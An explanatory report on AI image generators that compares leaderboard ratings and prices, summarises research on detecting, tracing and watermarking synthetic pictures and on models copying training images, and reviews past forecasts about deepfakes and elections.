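Arena puts Qwen-Image-2.1, again the best open model, at 86% of the leader's score. Because Elo ratings have no natural zero, this percentage is a poor measure of how close the two models are. The gap is about 200 points, so the leader would win roughly three votes in four.

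The ranking across all prompts has also changed quickly. In December 2025, the *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) from LMArena, as the site was then called, listed an OpenAI model first with a score of 1,264 and two Google models tied at 1,235. By August 2026, a Microsoft model was second, ahead of those from Google, Meta and xAI, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

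### Which kinds of generator are on the list

Neither site lists architectures, but the developers of many systems have published theirs. The table below gives examples, with ratings and prices from Artificial Analysis. Prices are for 1,000 pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a dash means the site lists no price.

| System | Kind | Released | Elo | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 (high) | autoregressive | 2025 | 1010 | $167 |
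| FLUX.2 [dev] | flow | 2025 | 1000 | $12 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Transformer with diffusion | 2025 | 944 | – |
| GLM-Image | tokens, then diffusion | 2026 | 889 | $50 |
| Qwen Image | flow | 2025 | 888 | $20 |
| Infinity 8B | token, next scale | 2025 | 874 | $1.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | flow | 2024 | 839 | $65 |
| Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | diffusion | 2023 | 677 | $9 |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 2022 | 542 | $20 |
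| Janus Pro | token, next token | 2025 | 532 | $0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion | 2022 | 455 | $44 |

The differences within each family are much larger than those between the families. FLUX.2 [dev] would win about 96% of votes against Stable Diffusion 1.5, although flow and diffusion models are closely related. GPT Image 1 would win about 94% against Janus Pro, although both are autoregressive. A system's family is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in a vote. These systems also differ in model size, training data and later tuning, and their effects cannot be separated from the votes alone.

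The leading commercial systems are harder to classify. Google, for example, has not disclosed the architecture or training method of Nano Banana Pro, which had a rating of 1100. The votes therefore cannot show whether diffusion, token prediction or a mixture of the two produces the most popular pictures.

No system on the list with a published architecture is a stand-alone GAN. Developers still use adversarial training for several fast models, which they distilled from slower ones using a discriminator.

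| Fast model | Elo | Price | Slower model | Elo | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Lightning | 719 | $1.90 | Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | 677 | $9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 828 | $40 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 839 | $65 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 803 | $3 | FLUX.1 [dev] | 841 | $25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo | 721 | – | Stable Diffusion 3 Large | 838 | – |

Distilled models vary in how they rate against their originals. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo is level with its slower original within the margin of error, while Stable Diffusion 3 Large would win about two-thirds of votes against its Turbo version. SDXL Lightning is rated above the model it came from, whereas the human judges in Kang and colleagues' study preferred the original diffusion models to the distilled ones. ByteDance made SDXL Lightning from Stability AI's model, so the gain may come from ByteDance's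 choice of training pictures as well as from distillation.

### Price and resolution

Prices are only loosely related to voters' preferences. Artificial Analysis lists GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at about 21 cents a picture and Meta's Muse Image, rated 1112, at 1 cent, yet Sunburst would win only about 62% of votes between the two. Infinity 8B, a token model, costs less than a fifth of a cent a picture and has a higher rating than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which costs 6.5 cents. Prices include the seller's margin, so they are only a rough guide to how much computation each system needs.

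Price also depends on the settings. Arena puts the median cost of a Sunburst picture at 4 cents, lower than Artificial Analysis does, probably because Artificial Analysis lists the model at its "max" setting. P-Image-Ideogram appears in the September table at five settings. From the lowest to the second highest, the price rises from 0.3 to 1.5 cents and the rating from 916 to 997. The highest setting costs 3.3 cents and is rated 984, which is within the margin of error of the second highest. Changing the settings of a single model can therefore change its rating by 81 points.

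Commercial systems now offer much larger pictures than the 256-pixel images used in most research. Google sells Nano Banana Pro pictures at up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. A picture at that size costs 24 cents, compared with 13.4 cents at 1,024 or 2,048 pixels, and has 16 times as many pixels as the smallest size. A second network may supply some of the extra pixels, as in many earlier systems.

### What voters reward

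Voters judge images partly on how well they follow the prompt. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article about the launch of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, describes the votes as a test of this. A realistic image can therefore lose to a less realistic one that matches the prompt better.

Votes also depend on how well a system renders text in its pictures. Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Image-2.6 scored 79 points higher than its predecessor across all of Arena's prompts and 91 points higher on those that call for text. A system can therefore rise in the ranking by spelling the words on a shop sign correctly, without making anything else in its pictures more realistic.

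People can also favour pictures that look less like ordinary photographs. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people rated the attractiveness of 614 photographed faces and of faces from 23 generators on a 1-to-7 scale. The photographs averaged 3.10, and the faces from every generator scored higher. The smallest difference was 0.34 points, for Stable Diffusion 3.

Synthetic faces can be attractive without passing as real. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people grey, tightly cropped faces without hair or jewellery. Participants rated the synthetic faces more attractive than the real ones, with averages of 4.58 and 3.55 out of 7, but still recognised 65% of the synthetic faces as synthetic.

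The three pictures that players misjudged most often in Microsoft's quiz were all real photographs with unusual light, colours or scenes. Only 12.6% of players recognised the hardest one, a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, as real. Roca and colleagues observe that most diffusion products aim for attractive, professional-looking pictures, while the synthetic pictures that most often fool people look realistic but not professional. Tuning a system to please voters could therefore make its pictures easier to recognise as synthetic.

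Variety hardly affects the votes. A voter compares one picture from each system, so a system that gave nearly the same good picture every time someone entered the same prompt would lose no votes for it. This matters most for distilled models, because Kang and colleagues found that distillation can reduce variety. Neither a vote on single pictures nor a real-or-fake test would reveal that loss.

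## Forensic experiments: detection, tracing and copied training images

Most software built to recognise synthetic pictures failed when image generation moved from GANs to diffusion models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real photographs, the best GAN detector in a 2022 comparison found 99.7% of GAN pictures but only 25.7% of diffusion pictures. Retraining solved the problem for known generators, but detectors still often fail on pictures from new generators and on pictures that have circulated online. Diffusion models also reproduce their training pictures more often than GANs do.

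### The trace that upsampling leaves

A typical GAN generator starts from a small grid of values and doubles its width and height several times. One common way to double a row is to insert a zero after each value and fill the gaps with a learned filter. The constant row 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and a filter with weights ½, 1, ½ makes it constant again. If training leaves the middle weight at 0.9, the result is 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1 and so on, a faint ripple that repeats every two pixels.

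The ripple is easier to see in the frequency spectrum, which records how strongly a picture varies at each spacing. If $X(f)$ is the spectrum of the original row, with $f$ in cycles per pixel, the row with zeros has the spectrum

$$X_{\text{up}}(f)=X(2f).$$

Because $X$ repeats after every whole cycle, $X(2f)$ repeats after every half cycle. Inserting zeros therefore adds a second copy of the spectrum, centred on the highest frequency that the pixels can hold. The filter must remove this copy, and anything it misses appears as bright peaks at regular intervals. Faults in earlier doublings leave longer ripples. In a generator that enlarges an image from 32 to 256 pixels in three doublings, a fault in the first doubling produces a ripple eight pixels long.

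A detector can learn these ripples because the generator applies the same filters to every picture, whatever the subject. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, made them visible by subtracting a denoised copy of each picture from the original and averaging the remainders:

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(X_i-f(X_i)\big),$$

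where $X_i$ is now a whole picture and $f$ is the denoising filter. With 1,000 pictures, the shared pattern $\hat F$ keeps its full strength while random variation shrinks about 32-fold.

Strong peaks appeared in images from three GANs, two token models (VQGAN and DALL-E Mini) and three diffusion models (Latent Diffusion, Stable Diffusion and GLIDE). The peaks were much weaker for DALL-E 2 and for Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, ADM. Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion turn their codes into pixels with a decoder much like VQGAN's, which probably explains their peaks. The decoder cannot explain GLIDE's peaks, because GLIDE works directly on pixels.

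Diffusion models can leave a different trace from GANs. In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) found that diffusion models produce too little of the finest detail, whereas earlier studies had found too much in GAN pictures. Ricker and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the diffusion training loss, which favours how a picture looks over exact fine detail. The cause of the GAN traces is less settled. Most explanations involve upsampling, but some researchers attribute the traces to a bias in convolutional layers or to a discriminator that gives poor feedback on fine detail.

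### One GAN as the training set

Before diffusion models became popular, a detector trained on one GAN could recognise images from many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a standard convolutional classifier on 360,000 pictures from ProGAN and as many photographs, covering 20 subjects. They tested it on images from 11 generators, including ProGAN, and measured its average precision. This score shows how well a detector ranks synthetic pictures above real ones, with guessing scoring 50%.

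The detector scored 98.5% on StyleGAN, 98.1% on GauGAN and 88.2% on BigGAN. A version trained slightly differently scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after the researchers had written their first draft. The researchers blurred and compressed some of the training pictures, and without this step the score fell to 67.0% on GauGAN and 72.2% on BigGAN. Increasing the number of subjects in the training pictures from 2 to 16 raised the average score from 81.3% to 91.4%.

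ProGAN and BigGAN had relatively few visible peaks in this study, and the detector still recognised ProGAN pictures after they were blurred, so it must also have used other cues. As their title suggests, Wang and colleagues did not expect the detector's success to last. They also pointed out that a forger can choose from many pictures and needs only one that passes.

### GAN detectors on diffusion pictures

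Ricker and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison, using five GANs and five diffusion models all trained on the same bedroom photographs, so differences in subject could not affect the result. For each generator, they tested existing detectors on 10,000 synthetic pictures and 10,000 photographs, and counted how many of the synthetic pictures each detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of the photographs.

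The best detector was a later design, also trained on ProGAN, that avoids shrinking the picture in its first layer. Its detection rate fell from 99.7% on GANs to 25.7% on diffusion models, and the rate for Wang and colleagues' detector fell from 74.3% to 9.0%. Picture quality does not explain the drop. ProjectedGAN has a better FID than ADM on these bedrooms (1.52 against 1.90), yet the best detector found 99.3% of ProjectedGAN's pictures and only 5.2% of ADM's.

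Diffusion pictures could still be detected, however. When Ricker and colleagues retrained Wang and colleagues' design on pictures from a single diffusion model, it recognised that model's pictures almost perfectly. A detector trained only on ADM found over 90% of the pictures from each of the other four diffusion models. Detectors trained on diffusion pictures also worked on GAN pictures, but not vice versa. Ricker and colleagues suggest that diffusion pictures contain fewer detectable faults, so a detector that has learned to find those faults can also find the more obvious ones in GAN pictures.

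Corvi and colleagues found weaker transfer with more varied pictures. They trained the same later detector design twice, once on 362,000 ProGAN pictures and once on 200,000 from Latent Diffusion. To imitate social media, they cropped the test pictures, shrank them to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed them. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector scores a random synthetic picture higher than a random photograph (50% for guessing).

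| Test pictures | Kind | Trained on ProGAN | Trained on Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | GAN | 100 | 78.3 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| VQGAN | token | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| DALL-E Mini | token | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Latent Diffusion | diffusion | 89.4 | 99.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | diffusion | 93.7 | 100 |
| ADM | diffusion | 77.2 | 81.9 |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 64.4 | 74.2 |

The detector trained on Latent Diffusion did better on the two token models than on ADM and DALL-E 2, even though ADM and DALL-E 2 are also diffusion models. The decoder that produces the final pixels seems to affect detection more than whether the model before it removes noise or predicts tokens.

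The detectors were less useful than these AUCs suggest. Averaged over all 12 generators tested, the ProGAN-trained detector had an AUC of 90.8% but an accuracy of only 61.5%. It usually scored synthetic pictures higher than photographs, but the cut-off that suited ProGAN was wrong for other generators. Corvi and colleagues then averaged the two detectors' outputs and adjusted the cut-off using two photographs and two synthetic pictures per generator. This raised accuracy from 64.5% to 87.8%, but labelled examples from an unknown generator would rarely be available in practice.

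File formats can also distort such tests. Cameras usually save photographs as compressed JPEG files, while researchers often save synthetic pictures uncompressed, so a detector may learn to recognise compression instead of synthesis. According to *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), the widely used GenImage benchmark has this bias, and evaluators now compress its synthetic pictures to reduce it.

### Using general image features

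Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, explained why GAN detectors mistook other generators' images for photographs. Wang and colleagues' detector identified only 3% of Latent Diffusion images and 5% of those from ADM and DALL-E Mini as fake, but classified over 99% of photographs as real. It had learned to detect ProGAN's faults and classified any image without them as real.

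To solve this, they used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures but never trained to separate real from fake. They kept its weights fixed and used it to turn each picture into a list of 768 features. A simple linear classifier then learned from ProGAN pictures and photographs which combinations of features suggested a fake. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures.

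| Test pictures | Wang and colleagues' detector | CLIP, all weights retrained | CLIP, weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 59.0% | 60.6% | 94.5% |
| Latent Diffusion, no guidance | 51.3% | 50.7% | 94.2% |
| Latent Diffusion, with guidance | 51.9% | 51.0% | 73.8% |
| ADM | 51.9% | 50.7% | 70.0% |
| DALL-E Mini | 52.3% | 53.2% | 86.8% |

Retraining all of CLIP's weights removed the benefit, so the improvement came from keeping the features fixed, not from using a larger network. The method also worked in the other direction, with a linear classifier trained on Latent Diffusion images reaching an average precision of 97% on GAN images, compared with 60% for a conventionally trained network. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP features are largely independent of low-level traces, which helps explain why they also work on generators with different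 upsampling layers.

Guidance made Latent Diffusion's images much harder to detect. Most people use diffusion models with guidance, so detectors probably perform worse in practice than tests on unguided images suggest.

### Token models and current commercial generators

Token models caused the same problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *D³QE*, trained several detectors on 100,000 LlamaGen pictures and 100,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested them on seven token models, seven GANs and six diffusion models. The table gives the accuracy of the two older designs and their own.

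| Test pictures | Wang and colleagues' design | Ojha and colleagues' design | D³QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 99.9% | 89.9% | 97.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 95.7% | 84.3% | 92.3% |
| VAR | 50.3% | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| Infinity | 50.9% | 71.7% | 62.9% |
| All seven token models | 64.9% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| GANs | 50.0% | 80.7% | 83.7% |
| Diffusion models | 51.2% | 78.4% | 78.6% |

The older convolutional detector worked on Janus-Pro, which uses LlamaGen's tokenizer, but was no better than guessing on VAR and Infinity, which have their own tokenizers. This is further evidence that such detectors mostly recognise the decoder.

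D³QE adds a cue specific to token models, which is how often each codebook entry appears. When Zhang and colleagues passed pictures through LlamaGen's tokenizer, the most common entries appeared three to five times as often in generated pictures as in photographs, while rare entries appeared less often. One reason is that developers often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. This is a small-scale loss of variety, measurable even when each picture looks convincing. But the cue added little to accuracy. CLIP features alone gave 79.6% on the token models, and the full method gave 82.1%.

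Detectors can also go out of date as new generators appear. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, warn that a network adapted to particular generators tends to memorise their fingerprints, which soon become obsolete. Their detector, which uses features from a network trained on pictures without captions, averaged an AUC of 97.4% on 14 generators absent from its training. As in Corvi and colleagues' tests, a high AUC does not guarantee that a fixed cut-off will work for every generator.

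An unfamiliar subject can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as an unfamiliar generator. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found that no existing detector was more than 53.68% accurate on scientific figures made by GPT and Google's Nano Banana models. After training on figures from both sources, the best detector reached 95.58%, but detectors trained on figures from only one source did much worse on the other.

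### Pictures that have circulated online

Pictures shared online are usually resized and compressed, which weakens fine traces. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this problem, with pictures from 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration. Entrants received training pictures from 20 open generators, while the organisers kept pictures from commercial generators for later tests. One entry combined two networks of 7 billion parameters each and could check about 2.2 pictures a second on an A100 processor, or 190,000 a day, so a large platform would need many such processors.

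Detectors are often tested on Chameleon, a collection of realistic synthetic pictures from art and model-sharing sites. *DetectZoo* (2026) ran 15 detectors on it, and all did much worse than on older benchmarks, often close to guessing. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports better results for a detector trained on a platform's own data. The system, which checks millions of posts a day, reached 86.0% accuracy, more than 20 points above ten earlier methods.

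AI-made or AI-edited pictures that people have used to support claims about real events are still harder to detect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 of them for *WildAIGC-Bench*, along with 638 photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers confirmed each label using evidence such as a creator's admission or the unedited original. The table gives average results for three kinds of detector.

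| Kind of detector | Number tested | AI pictures found | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Language models trained for forensics | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose language models that accept images | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% |

The classifier that did best on eight other benchmarks averaged 95.0% accuracy on them but only 60.6% here, with real and AI pictures weighted equally. Local edits were especially hard to detect. For 17 of 20 edited pictures, most detectors classified both the edit and the original photograph as real. A local edit leaves most of the photograph unchanged, so a detector that assesses the picture as a whole has little altered content to detect.

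The general-purpose models often relied on knowledge of events instead of traces in the pixels. Kimi-K3, for example, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the fire. The models also used captions and visible watermarks as clues. On 12 posts where cropping removed both, their average detection rate fell by 45 percentage points. Because the generator was often unknown, the benchmark cannot show which images in circulation are hardest to detect: those from GANs, diffusion models or token-based generators.

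### How many flagged pictures are synthetic

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when synthetic pictures are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the pictures is synthetic, and a detector finds a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of photographs, then the share of flagged pictures that are synthetic is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate system in Yu and colleagues' test, detected 60.00% of synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged 1.57% of photographs. At those rates, among 10,000 pictures, 100 of them synthetic, it would flag 60 synthetic pictures and about 155 photographs, so only 28% of the flagged pictures would be synthetic. If half of the 10,000 were synthetic, 97% of the flagged pictures would be.

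The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 10 false alarms among 638 photographs. Yu and colleagues also chose photographs that resembled the fake pictures, so the rate for holiday snapshots could be quite different.

### Tracing a picture to its generator

Attribution means identifying which model made a picture. Corvi and colleagues' averaged patterns differ between models because they depend on each model's layers and learned weights. An investigator can estimate a pattern for each candidate model and look for the best match, or train a classifier to identify the model directly. Attribution is harder than detecting that a picture is synthetic. In *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026), a baseline system scored 0.80 at separating real from AI pictures but 0.45 at identifying the generator.

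Models with an autoencoder allow a more direct test. When a token model's encoder processes a picture the model generated, the resulting vectors tend to lie close to codebook entries, while a photograph's vectors usually lie further away. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) uses this difference in encoding error to separate generated pictures from natural ones. A similar method for latent diffusion measures how accurately the model's autoencoder reconstructs a picture.

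Both tests require access to the autoencoder, which the developers of closed models seldom publish. The tests also cannot tell apart two models that use the same autoencoder, such as LlamaGen and Janus-Pro. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so investigators have to search for an input that reproduces the picture or train an encoder themselves.

### Three places for a watermark

Developers can make images easier to trace by marking them during generation, as some laws now require. They can put the mark in the decoder, the starting noise or the choice of tokens.

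In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues trained a network to read a hidden 48-bit message from a picture. They then adjusted a latent diffusion model's decoder until every picture it produced carried the same chosen message, while a second loss kept the pictures looking as they had before. The watermark adds no computation when the model generates a picture, and the same method can be used with a token model's decoder or a GAN's generator.

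A checker can tolerate some misread bits. If an unmarked picture gives 48 random bits, the chance that at least 41 match the message is

$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{48}{k}\approx 3\times10^{-7},$$

or about 3 in 10 million. This is far below the false-alarm rate of any detector described above.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) left the diffusion model unchanged and wrote a pattern of rings into the frequency spectrum of its starting noise. Some samplers add no fresh noise along the way, so a checker can run them approximately in reverse, from the finished picture to the starting noise, and look for the rings. This requires the model and many passes through the network.

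A secret key divides the codebook of image tokens into two halves, and the sampler slightly raises the probability of every token in the favoured half. A detector then encodes the picture again and counts the favoured tokens. An unmarked picture with 256 tokens should have about 128 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 8 if the tokens are independent, while a marked picture might have 192.

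The main difficulty is that encoding a finished picture does not return the exact tokens that produced it. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* explains that this happens because developers train the encoder and decoder to reproduce the picture, not the tokens. A mark can still survive considerable mismatch. If half the tokens in the example changed at random, the count would fall from 192 to about 160, which is still four standard deviations above the unmarked average.

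These marks generally survive ordinary compression and light editing better than heavy editing or deliberate attack. Fernandez and colleagues could still identify more than 90% of marked pictures after cropping them to a tenth of their area. Many generators add no mark, so a picture without one is not necessarily a photograph.

### Copied training pictures

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that diffusion models sometimes reproduce training pictures almost exactly. They took the captions of the 350,000 most often repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures for each. When many of the 500 were nearly identical, they compared them with the original. They found 94 close copies, about 1 for every 3,700 captions. The rate for ordinary prompts is probably much lower, since repetition in the training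 set makes copying more likely.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" compared diffusion models with GANs on CIFAR-10 by generating about a million pictures from each of several published models. Two diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 training pictures, while five GANs reproduced between 49 and 150. The GAN with the most copies had about the same FID, a measure of image quality, as the diffusion model with 301, so higher quality alone does not explain the difference. GANs may copy less because their generators never receive the training pictures directly, although this does not prevent copying entirely.

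Copying also depends on training time and the size of the training set. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that diffusion models learn to make good new pictures early in training and begin to copy only later. The time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training pictures. This helps explain why large models rarely copy, even though a diffusion model that minimised its loss exactly would only reproduce its training pictures.

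Token models also reproduce training images. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, recovered 698 ImageNet training pictures, about 0.05% of the training set, from the 2-billion-parameter version of VAR. They gave the model the opening tokens of training pictures and let it complete the rest. Their count therefore reflects what someone who already has part of a picture can recover, not how often the model copies by chance, and is not comparable with Carlini and colleagues' counts.

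A related test checks only whether a particular picture was in the training set. *ICAS* (2025) presents one for token models. A positive result can help establish which pictures a developer used, but it does not show that the model can reproduce them.

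## The record of forecasts about synthetic images

Forecasters writing between 2018 and 2020 were mostly right that synthetic pictures would soon pass as photographs. But they assumed GANs would make them, and some expected harm to elections several years too early. Fact-checkers rarely saw AI-generated pictures before spring 2023, although GANs had been making convincing faces since about 2020.

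A forecaster may predict how good synthetic images will get, which technique will make them, or how much harm people will do with them, and can be right about one and wrong about the others.

### Synthetic faces in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford on how criminals, states and others might misuse AI. It covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. One figure showed four synthetic faces from GAN papers of 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017, each more realistic than the last. The report called the newest synthetic images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs" and warned that people could use such pictures to impersonate others or sway public opinion.

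The forecast was only slightly early for faces. In the StyleGAN2 experiment published in 2022, people did no better than chance at telling real faces from synthetic ones. For other subjects, the forecast was too strong in 2018, because GANs were best at close-up faces. But by 2023, when the five years ended, people sorting real pictures of mixed subjects from synthetic ones were right only about 61% of the time, so the forecast of quality held up well.

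Within the five years, diffusion models and token Transformers overtook GANs, the technique used in the figure. The researchers had not predicted that GANs would stay ahead, and they had cautioned against expecting quick progress on any particular task, but all their evidence on image generation came from GANs.

### Scott Alexander's bet on composition

In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems, and expected them to disappear within months. A commenter called Vitor thought that solving them fully might be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on it that June.

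Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet about AI image generators. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt described a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven is holding a key. Scott Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

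| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; the bet's judge, Gwern, agreed that he had won |

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and staff at the data-labelling company Surge AI passed only one of the three prompts he had counted. Other forecasters also expected success too soon. The answer to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was no, but its 85 forecasters gave a community estimate of 90%, and Alexander quotes 62% from prediction markets.

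Alexander was right about the result but wrong about the timing. His guess about the method fits GPT-4o, whose image generator is autoregressive and built into a language model. But diffusion models had already improved from getting none of the prompts right to getting three right. Comparing finished products also cannot isolate which part of a system caused the improvement.

The terms tested whether a model could ever get a prompt right, not whether it usually did. If each picture is right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten is

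$$1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which reaches one half when $p$ is only about 0.067. A model that was right one time in fifteen would have had an even chance of passing a prompt. GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, which is much stronger evidence than the bet required.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build wholes correctly from their parts. Alexander had found that GPT-4o still failed a harder prompt, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. Marcus also suggested that the five prompts, public since 2022, might have been in the training data. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o managed other prompts of similar difficulty. Vitor conceded, but complained that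 Alexander had shifted the terms slightly and claimed victory too soon.

### Harm to elections

Most early forecasts of harm concerned deepfake videos, which usually put one person's face or words on another, so these forecasts are only indirect evidence about still images. In June 2018 the law researcher Rebecca Crootof, a co-author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, bet a cocktail that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. For her to win, the video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), which quotes Wired.

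Metaculus posed a narrower question, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, on whether a deepfake video about a candidate in the 2018 American elections would reach 2 million views. The community estimated a 20% chance, and the answer was no.

Some commentators expected a deepfake to upend the 2020 American election. Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) quotes the RAND Corporation's conclusion that the deepfakes "did not come". NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020) reported that they were absent because selective editing and plain lies already worked. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, found perhaps one notable case, a fake persona with a GAN-made profile picture in a campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter.

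The best evidence on timing comes from Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024). *AMMeBa* had people classify the pictures and videos behind false claims in nearly 136,000 English-language fact checks, up to November 2023. AI-generated content was rare until spring 2023 and then increased sharply, but simple methods still made up the majority when the study ended. The most common was to attach a false description to a picture, often an unaltered one. The study covers only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, so it doesn't measure everything that circulated.

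Forecasters did better when the threshold for harm was lower. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked only whether a harmful deepfake would become front-page news at a major outlet. The estimated probability was 75%, and the answer was yes. But such a question partly measures journalists' interest. Dufour and colleagues found that heavy press coverage of AI fakes came well before the fakes were common.

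Another question was whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025. The answer was no, and the displayed estimate on Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) is 1%. Even so, the community's score was −51.7, on a scale where a constant estimate of 50% scores zero. A constant estimate of 65% would have scored about the same as the community. Forecasters evidently thought the event quite likely for much of the period and changed their minds later.

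### Tim Hwang's forecasts of 2020

Tim Hwang, a researcher on AI policy, was more sceptical about the harm deepfakes would cause and gave more detail about what they required. In *Deepfakes: Primer and Forecast* (Hwang, 2020), written for a NATO-accredited research centre, he wrote that a deepfake required a large set of pictures or recordings of the target, specialised processors, technical skill, and software, most of it free. Some of the best research had used eight processors costing several thousand dollars each. He concluded that machine learning could not simulate "anyone and anything", because quality would fall where data on the target were scarce.

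Hwang expected simple manipulations such as face swaps to become easy, because apps were already making them. He thought detectors would contain them, since a popular tool leaves many examples to train a detector on. In *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2020, Hwang again ranked fakes tailored by skilled groups as the greater threat. He expected that training time, the supply of data and the need to avoid identification would limit their use.

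Hwang's estimate of costs was reasonable for the GANs and face-swap tools of 2020, but it did not hold for text-to-image models. Developers train a single model on pictures of almost everything, and users only have to describe what they want, for a few cents a picture. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* reports that realistic fakes now require considerably less data, computing power and money. Hwang foresaw that the tools would become widely available, but not that they would be so general.

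His forecast about detection was also too optimistic. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes: Think Again* had disputed both this forecast and his confidence that the major platforms would keep deepfakes away from large audiences. Retrained detectors do recognise images from known generators, as he expected, but ordinary image classifiers detected little more than a quarter of the AI pictures that people had attached to claims about real events.

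Hwang was right about how people would use synthetic images, at least until late 2023. He argued that a picture's realism does not determine whether a false story spreads, and that propagandists would prefer cheap methods. One of his examples was a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that people circulated as a picture of the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982. Dufour and colleagues found this kind of false description most often. Their counts cannot test his claim about tailored fakes, because a single fake released just before a vote could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

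### Whether the change of method mattered

The record on quality mostly supports the view that forecasters can ignore the technique, since pictures get better whichever one is in use. GANs kept improving after diffusion models overtook them, and the best adversarial model of 2026 has a better FID than the standard diffusion Transformer of 2023. Someone who predicted in 2018 only that synthetic pictures would keep getting more realistic would have been right.

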